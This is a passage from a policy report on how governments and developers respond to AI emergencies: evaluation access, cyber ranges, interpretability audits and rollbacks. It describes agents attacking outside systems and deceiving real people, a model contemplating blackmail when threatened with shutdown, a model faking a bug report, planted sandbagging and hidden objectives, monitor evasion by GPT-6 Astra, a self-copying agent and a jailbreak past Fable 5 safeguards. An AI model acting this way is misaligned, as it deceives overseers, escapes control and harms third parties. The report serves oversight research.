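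AISI had some warning. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. A week before the alert, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But these evaluations measured whether a model could break into a simulated network, and AISI didn't expect an agent to deceive real people in the process. It discovered the deception through unusual network traffic rather than a test result.

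AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, about nine weeks after the alert, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluations. It had tightened controls on the agents' internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs them.

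AISI could still do some testing in the meantime. On September 28 it published results from simulations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But in a hacking emergency, ministers would probably most want its highest-risk cyber evaluations. If the criminal group in the earlier example had attacked the hospitals in August, AISI would have had to choose between running those evaluations in an environment it no longer trusted and delaying them.

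The incident also suggests that secure computing may not be a fixed part of the platform. Moderna's safety record carried over from one vaccine to the next, but a sandbox that is safe for one model may be unsafe for a more capable one. Evaluators therefore need to recheck it whenever the models improve.

AISI also found it hard to explain the behaviour. In its first report, it described the evidence as mixed and couldn't say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. On October 23, twelve weeks after the alert, it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. Transcripts show what an agent did and wrote, but investigators may need to look inside the model to find out why it acted as it did.

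### Access by permission

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. It said the agreements were flexible enough to allow a quick response to further progress in AI, but didn't say how long it would need to begin an evaluation in an emergency.

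Voluntary access has several gaps. A developer can decline to sign an agreement, and Meta wasn't among the five that signed. A developer that has signed can still withhold a particular model or interrupt testing. Anthropic paused external cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems during evaluations, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It had good reason to pause, but outside testers had to wait. A voluntary agreement also doesn't give the evaluator power to stop a release, even if an evaluation finds something alarming.

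Governments can test open-weight models without permission. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models. AISI also found that two other recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

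Because of that gap, a government that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model may have a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. However, the gap had been longer, at six to ten months, through most of 2025, and AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump. The government gets this warning only if it can test the closed model.

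Britain's access to new models came into question in September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic hadn't given the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which was available only to certain US organisations. On September 22, Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models. Reports soon followed that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

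The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that, according to a senior US official, the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. There is some logic to this, because if a new model can find flaws in software that US agencies use, each additional organisation that holds it before the agencies fix those flaws adds some risk. AISI's July incident probably weakened its case, though the official didn't cite it. But British hospitals and agencies use much of the same software, and they would be warned about the flaws later.

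On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the US administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was separate from the restart on October 1, which followed AISI's work on its own security.

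The disruption appears to have been limited. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But the US government needed no new law to cause the disruption, and a request to two companies was apparently enough. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

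A legal right to test models would make access less dependent on developers' goodwill. The European Commission can already request access under the AI Act, but the Act generally exempts testing before release, so the Commission might struggle to get a model at that stage, when an evaluation gives the most warning.

### How long a new test takes

After the July incident, AISI had a new danger to test for, that an agent might attack uninvolved people or organisations to complete its task. AISI published results from a new evaluation of this behaviour on September 28, two months after the alert, which is quick for research but slow for an emergency. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (These attacks reach victims by tampering with software they rely on.)

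AISI also needed harder versions of its existing tests, because once models pass every test, evaluators can no longer tell how much more capable the next one is. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time, even on the longest of them.

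AISI therefore spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to the Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI announced that two models had solved the range the first time AISI used it.

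| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

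Zero Energy partly addresses the problem of unforeseen threats. AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted route for the attacker, so they mainly tested whether a model could find and follow it. Zero Energy had no planted route, and the two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. A test like this can therefore reveal methods of attack that its designers hadn't thought of. But the designers still have to choose the goal, so a range for network attacks won't reveal a problem with invoices.

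The result has several weaknesses as evidence about real attacks. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI had also kept the internet switched off throughout, so the agents couldn't repeat the behaviour AISI saw in July.

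The findings reached decision-makers quickly. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI shared them with the prime minister before his public statement on AI on November 30. The NCSC published advice alongside the results. It told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably outdated, to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they couldn't maintain them properly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said that organisations now needed to follow it more urgently.

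OpenAI tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it, but the NCSC issued that advice about two weeks after the release. By then, an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had kept many of its online benefit services down for days.

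## Interpretability tools for diagnosing unfamiliar behaviour

After an incident such as AISI's in July 2026, investigators can read what the agent wrote, but the reasons it gave may be incomplete or wrong. Interpretability researchers look for the cause in the model's internal activity.

Interpretability tools might suit an emergency that nobody predicted, because they work the same way on any behaviour. An engineer who can record a model's activity while it plans a cyberattack can also record it while it reads an invoice. To study a new behaviour, investigators use the same software and supply new examples. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would probably find a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit.

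### One diagnosis, step by step

Suppose the developer of the payment agents has collected 200 invoices that the agents paid wrongly and 200 similar ones that they paid correctly, but nobody knows why the agents got the first 200 wrong.

The engineers start by recording the model's activations, the long list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and updates. They run all 400 invoices through the model and save the lists from one or more layers. They need the weights to do this, so if the model is closed, outside investigators depend on the developer.

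Next, the engineers break the activations into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, because a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. The usual tool for untangling them is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary:

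h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of one pattern in this activation. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the rebuilt activation is as close as possible to the original while nearly all the f values stay at zero. Another AI model then reads passages in which each pattern is active and writes a short label for it. Anthropic found more than 30 million patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, although Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

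The engineers then compare the two sets of invoices. Features for dates and currencies will be active in both. Perhaps a feature labelled "refunds" is active on 190 of the wrongly paid invoices and only five of the others. That would suggest the agents are mistaking bills for refunds. But the feature could also be active as a side effect of the error, or because of something else on the form.

To find out, the engineers set the feature's strength to zero while the model reads the 200 problem invoices, and count the wrong payments. If the errors almost disappear, the feature probably helps to cause them. The engineers should also suppress an unrelated feature of similar strength, because any interference with a model may change its behaviour. They can also strengthen features. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated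 conversations.

### Diagnoses in real models

Anthropic researchers made a diagnosis of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different tool to read the activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how far an activation disposes the model to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation alters the activity in the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand sample texts. This gives one matrix per layer, J. For any new activation h, they then compute

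scores = W × norm(Jh)

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into words, and norm rescales the numbers. The highest scores give a short list of words, some of which may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job as an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, "leverage", "threat", "fake" and "fictional" all ranked high on the lists. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

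The model may have behaved well partly because it had recognised a test. To check, the researchers removed the activity associated with 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake" and "simulation", and ran the scenario another 180 times. The share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. An evaluator who had seen only the first 180 runs, in which the model never attempted blackmail, would have missed the problem.

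Anthropic has also used the lens on material from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model failed to find a bug in some software, inserted a false one and presented it as a discovery. The lens ranked the word "panic" high when the model changed course and "fake" high as it began the edit, before the model had written any word suggesting deception.

Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. This failure, called emergent misalignment, surprised researchers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied it with sparse autoencoders in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and linked the change to features that resemble a persona, or character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises their work as showing that a single feature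 of this kind can increase or reduce the bad behaviour.

That later paper extracted the relevant pattern before training any model to misbehave, whereas earlier researchers had found it in models that were already misaligned. If the same is possible in large commercial models, developers could catalogue such patterns in advance and check them after every update. This would resemble the prototype-pathogen strategy for vaccines, but it would help only with failures that involve a catalogued pattern.

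### Blind audits

In all these cases the researchers had a good idea of what they were looking for. A blind audit is a better test of emergency diagnosis. One team plants a problem in a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because the graders supposedly liked it. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective, and the experiment tested both access to the model's internals and access to only its inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams had made productive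 use of interpretability tools, but an experiment with four teams and one planted objective can't show how much those tools added.

Gurnee and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, and never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective. This is an impressive result for a tool that needs so little compute. However, the researchers knew the objective and were checking for those two words. An auditor who did not know the objective would have had to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant".

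Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to compare tools on many models. It contains 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeded if at least one was correct. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool.

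| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | The model continues many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| User simulation with a helper model | The model writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | The agent fixes the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
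| Summaries of automated tests | The agent reads about the model's behaviour in standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes internal activity to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that do use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the most effective training against confession. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall.

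The interpretability tools did sometimes help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed the agent towards AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the prompting tools.

An investigator can also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. A more capable agent or an experienced engineer might have done better, but an emergency team would still have to choose the right explanation from a very large number of possibilities.

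### An audit against the clock

AISI researchers ran one of the few audits with a published time limit, testing for sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag, though the red team could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

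A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They read transcripts, tried different prompts, and trained probes (small classifiers that run on a model's activations) to detect deception. They judged only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones.

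The probes correctly signalled deception in one model, but the odd habits of the honest models also triggered the probes. The blue team had trouble deciding which results to trust. It then received another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and got two of the five right, fewer than guessing would have got on average.

Retraining worked much better as a remedy than as a diagnosis. Training a sandbagging model on one correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to restore its full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. In an emergency, a developer might be able to fix a fault of this kind without being sure which models had it.

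This was a hard test because the red team had trained the models directly to deceive the blue team. Taylor and colleagues note that sandbagging may be easier to detect when it arises by accident, and that one blue team and a handful of models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

### Failures that nobody planted

Planted problems may also be too easy to diagnose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, so the traces may stand out more than those of a fault that developed gradually in ordinary training.

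*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a short piece of code that generates random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and these names caused the error. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

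The researchers automated this method. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in the model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from real user conversations. For each case, it edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. This produced a large set of natural failures and a record of which edits affected them.

The researchers then tested three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. An AI model received a transcript and a proposed edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three kinds had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. The researchers tried other predictors and settings, and had a stronger AI model try to improve the prompts overnight, but the tools still didn't help. They often detected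 the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the concept had caused the behaviour.

This is probably the strongest evidence against relying on today's tools in an emergency, because an unfamiliar failure is likely to resemble these natural cases more than the planted ones. But the study didn't cover the whole diagnosis described earlier. The predictor could read the model's activations but not change them, and changing a feature is how an engineer tells a cause from a side effect. Its two main models were also much smaller than frontier models.

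The study's own method may be more useful than the tools it tested. An investigation cost about $1 to $2 and needed no access to the model's internals. Engineers with the payment problem could move the bank details on an invoice, rename a heading or change the currency, and see which edit stopped the wrong payments. That might be enough to warn customers and fix the prompt, even if nobody knew how the update had caused the error. The method is harder to use on an agent that has spent two days attacking outside systems, because investigators may be unable to recreate the conditions.

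### What sparse autoencoders miss

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was already disappointed with sparse autoencoders in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders' features could help recognise harmful requests, including some disguised by jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They compared detectors based on these features with ordinary probes that used all of the activations. The probes were nearly perfect. A detector based on one feature couldn't learn the training examples, and detectors that used about 20 features did distinctly worse than the probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

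Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because other researchers had also reported poor results. But they still considered autoencoders promising for exploring mysterious failures. They had used them to discover that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether the text ended in a bracket. To train an ordinary probe, by contrast, an engineer needs labelled examples of the thing to be detected, and at the start of an unfamiliar emergency nobody has those examples or even knows what to label.

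Even that advantage may be small. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods were about as good at revealing such flaws in a dataset. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known. Real models may behave differently, but investigators shouldn't clear a model just because they found no suspicious feature.

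The Jacobian lens also has limitations. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the listed concepts relate, so a list containing "supplier", "customer" and "refund" wouldn't reveal who was supposed to pay whom. Gurnee and colleagues also found that readings from roughly the first third of the model's layers were mostly unintelligible. They warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not show up in the lens.

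### Preparing the tools for each new model

Interpretability tools are less portable than a vaccine's lipid particle, because the patterns in one model's activations don't carry over directly to another's. A developer has to train a new sparse autoencoder for each model, often for several layers, and then label its features. Smith and colleagues say this takes major resources up front. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after their timed game had ended, understandably, since they had five models to investigate in little more than a week.

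Developers could do this work before releasing a model. Once a labelled dictionary exists, engineers can use it on invoices or cyberattacks without retraining it, and this is the method's closest resemblance to a vaccine platform. The Jacobian lens needs less preparation, since its matrices come from a calculation on a thousand texts and its output is already in words.

An emergency may begin with a new version of a model that nobody has prepared for. Smith and colleagues adapted existing autoencoders to a chat model by training them further on chat data, which worked about as well as training new ones from scratch. This suggests that small updates might not require new autoencoders. Smith and colleagues didn't measure how quickly a developer could adapt autoencoders this way during an emergency.

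Open-weight models have the advantage that anyone can prepare interpretability tools for them. But if the criminals who attacked the hospitals had retrained their copy, tools built for the public version might give misleading results.

### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. Reading it is often the quickest way for investigators to get evidence about an agent's reasons, but it has never been a complete explanation. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their method on such models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

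In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that chain of thought was becoming weaker evidence, because Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling it and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text, and said the risk might therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

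OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a passage from the system card that reports a decline on OpenAI's standard tests of monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decline "substantial". A model can become harder to investigate even as it behaves better overall, and in an emergency investigators would be examining a case in which it had behaved badly.

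Future designs could make a model's reasoning even harder to read. Astra uses looped transformers, in which text passes through the same layers more than once, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

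OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Interpretability is the obvious candidate, but developers would then rely more on tools that have so far added little in tests on natural failures. Researchers may also have to adapt those tools to looped models, since methods such as the Jacobian lens treat each layer as a separate stage.

### Hours, days or weeks

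In 2025, Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but that interpretability would probably take five to ten years to become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models. Anthropic set the more ambitious goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

The published evidence makes that goal look difficult to reach. The most successful tool in AuditBench found the hidden behaviour 58% of the time, with ten guesses allowed, and it wasn't an interpretability tool. These results support Amodei's argument that the research is urgent, since the gap he worried about is still wide. They also mean that an emergency plan shouldn't assume his MRI scan will be available. Amodei thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies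 to do.

No one appears to have measured how long it takes to go from discovering an unfamiliar failure in a frontier model to correctly explaining its cause, so any estimate involves a lot of guesswork. Anthropic's published examples don't include how long each diagnosis took. AuditBench limited its agent by the amount of text it could produce, and Karvonen and colleagues reported costs but not hours.

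If engineers can reproduce a failure at will, as with the invoice error, they could probably find the trigger within hours by editing inputs. If the developer had already prepared an autoencoder or a lens for that version of the model, a first look at its internal activity might also take only hours. Testing possible causes by changing features could take days, and the result might still be inconclusive. Without prepared tools, the work could take weeks.

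The hospital attack needs a different kind of diagnosis because the model is doing what the criminals asked. Investigators mainly need to know which software flaw it used, and they probably won't learn much from its activations that they can't learn from the attacked computers. Interpretability can help most with the agent that copied itself to rented machines, where investigators need to know why it did so and whether other copies of the model would do the same. A correct diagnosis is also likely to take longest in that case. AISI had the transcripts of its July incident and still needed twelve weeks to publish its further analysis, so a developer facing a runaway agent should expect to contain it before understanding why it acted as it did.

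## Rolling back, restricting and shutting down deployed models

A developer can stop a failure it can't yet explain, as long as it controls the model. Restoring the previous version would end the payment agents' errors, whatever their cause. The same step might work against a fault nobody had imagined, so containment is one of the more promising candidates for an AI equivalent of a vaccine platform.

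A deployment correction is any restriction that a developer places on a model after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the fullest early treatment of the idea. It borrows from cybersecurity the practice of planning in advance how to respond to a break-in. Developers need deployment corrections because testing won't find every danger, and because users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable.

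### The range of actions

O'Brien and colleagues list restricting who can use a model, how much they can use it, what it can do and what it can be used for, as well as shutting it down. They treat returning to an earlier version mainly as a fallback for customers. The table adds speeds, which are rough estimates for the first three actions and come from real cases for the last two.

| Action | What must exist beforehand | Speed | Cost to users | What it can't undo |
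|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a user | Logs, and accounts tied to real identities | Minutes, once the developer knows whom to block | None for most; severe for anyone blocked by mistake | Harm already done; the user may open another account |
| Cut usage limits | Limits that staff can change for each group of customers | Minutes to hours | Slower service for everyone affected | Harm that needs only a few requests |
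| Disable a tool or capability | Separate controls for each tool; filters on outputs | Hours for a tool; days or weeks for a new filter | Loss of legitimate uses | Dangerous information the model has already given out |
| Restore an earlier version | A working copy, enough computers to run it, and evidence that it lacks the fault | About a day | Loss of improvements; some customers' software may break | Money sent, or advice that people acted on |
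| Withdraw the model | Authority to act, and backup systems for customers | The same day | Loss of the service | Copies held by others, and the same ability in other models |

Developers can combine these actions. For example, a company could cut off the general public but keep the model running for hospitals and energy firms that it had approved in advance. That wouldn't always be safe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a developer considers maintaining access for approved customers but withdraws the model from everyone because it decides that attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

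Most of the preparation is organisational. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the earlier framework, notes that a developer also needs thresholds for acting and continuous logging and monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues add that customers who depend on a model for safety should agree on a fallback with the developer, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract should say that the developer may restrict the model in an emergency.

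They also recommend training staff for dangers that nobody has identified yet. The training would cover general thresholds for severity, temporary measures to use during an investigation, and whom to call. This general preparation costs little compared with building a model. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked incident-response playbooks third among AI security measures for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, though they disclosed this and RAND, a research institute, had the paper independently reviewed.

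Somebody must also have permission to act. At Toyota, any worker could pull a cord to stop the production line, and Amazon has given customer-support agents a similar power to remove faulty products from sale. An AI developer could let several teams restrict a model without waiting for the chief executive. It could also automate some responses, since an AI agent may do a lot of damage before a manager can respond. But false alarms will sometimes trigger automatic shutdowns, which become more disruptive as more customers depend on the model.

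Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it invented facts. Few businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer before withdrawing a model that thousands of other products use.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who used the chatbot for emotional support.

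OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, to reduce the worst effects, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

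Counting from Sunday, the adaptation time was a few hours for a partial remedy and about two days for a complete one. OpenAI didn't need a full diagnosis first, and on May 2, after the rollback, it still offered only an early assessment of the cause. It thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

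OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable evaluation and trial results and released the update.

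The trial was especially poor at catching this fault because users tend to rate a model highly when it flatters them. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even without precise measurements. Blocking releases over such concerns might help with unfamiliar faults, which tests for sycophancy aren't designed to catch.

Rollback worked here because the previous version was much less sycophantic and OpenAI could still run it. An older version won't help if it shares the fault, and a developer that doesn't know the cause may have to withdraw several versions to be safe. A rollback that takes a day is also too slow for some failures. If the developer of the payment agents needed 24 hours to restore the old model, customers would have to stop all automatic payments in the meantime or keep losing money.

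### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the US government about the planned release several times and met no objection.

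On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Using this method, they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order under its export-control powers. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described this as the first known use of those powers to regulate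 a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that day. If it had verified in advance which customers were American, it might have been able to keep serving them. The National Law Review warned businesses that the suspension could interrupt any service that sent requests to Fable 5, including software that switched to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available as a fallback.

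Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it argued that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If Anthropic is right, the suspension withheld very little from attackers. However, the company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and the public account of the evidence comes largely from Anthropic itself.

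Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupted harmless coding work more often. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1.

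Anthropic withdrew the model in less than a day but took 19 days to bring it back. Restarting is often harder than stopping, because somebody has to take responsibility for saying that the danger has passed. O'Brien and colleagues mention a similar case in which AstraZeneca paused a COVID-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill and then needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue.

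### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which would give the US government a dedicated power to order shutdowns. Large developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop their models from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut a model down completely. The developer would carry out any order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill doesn't give officials their own switch or direct access to a company's servers.

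The bill covers an AI system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The secretary of homeland security would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

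The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

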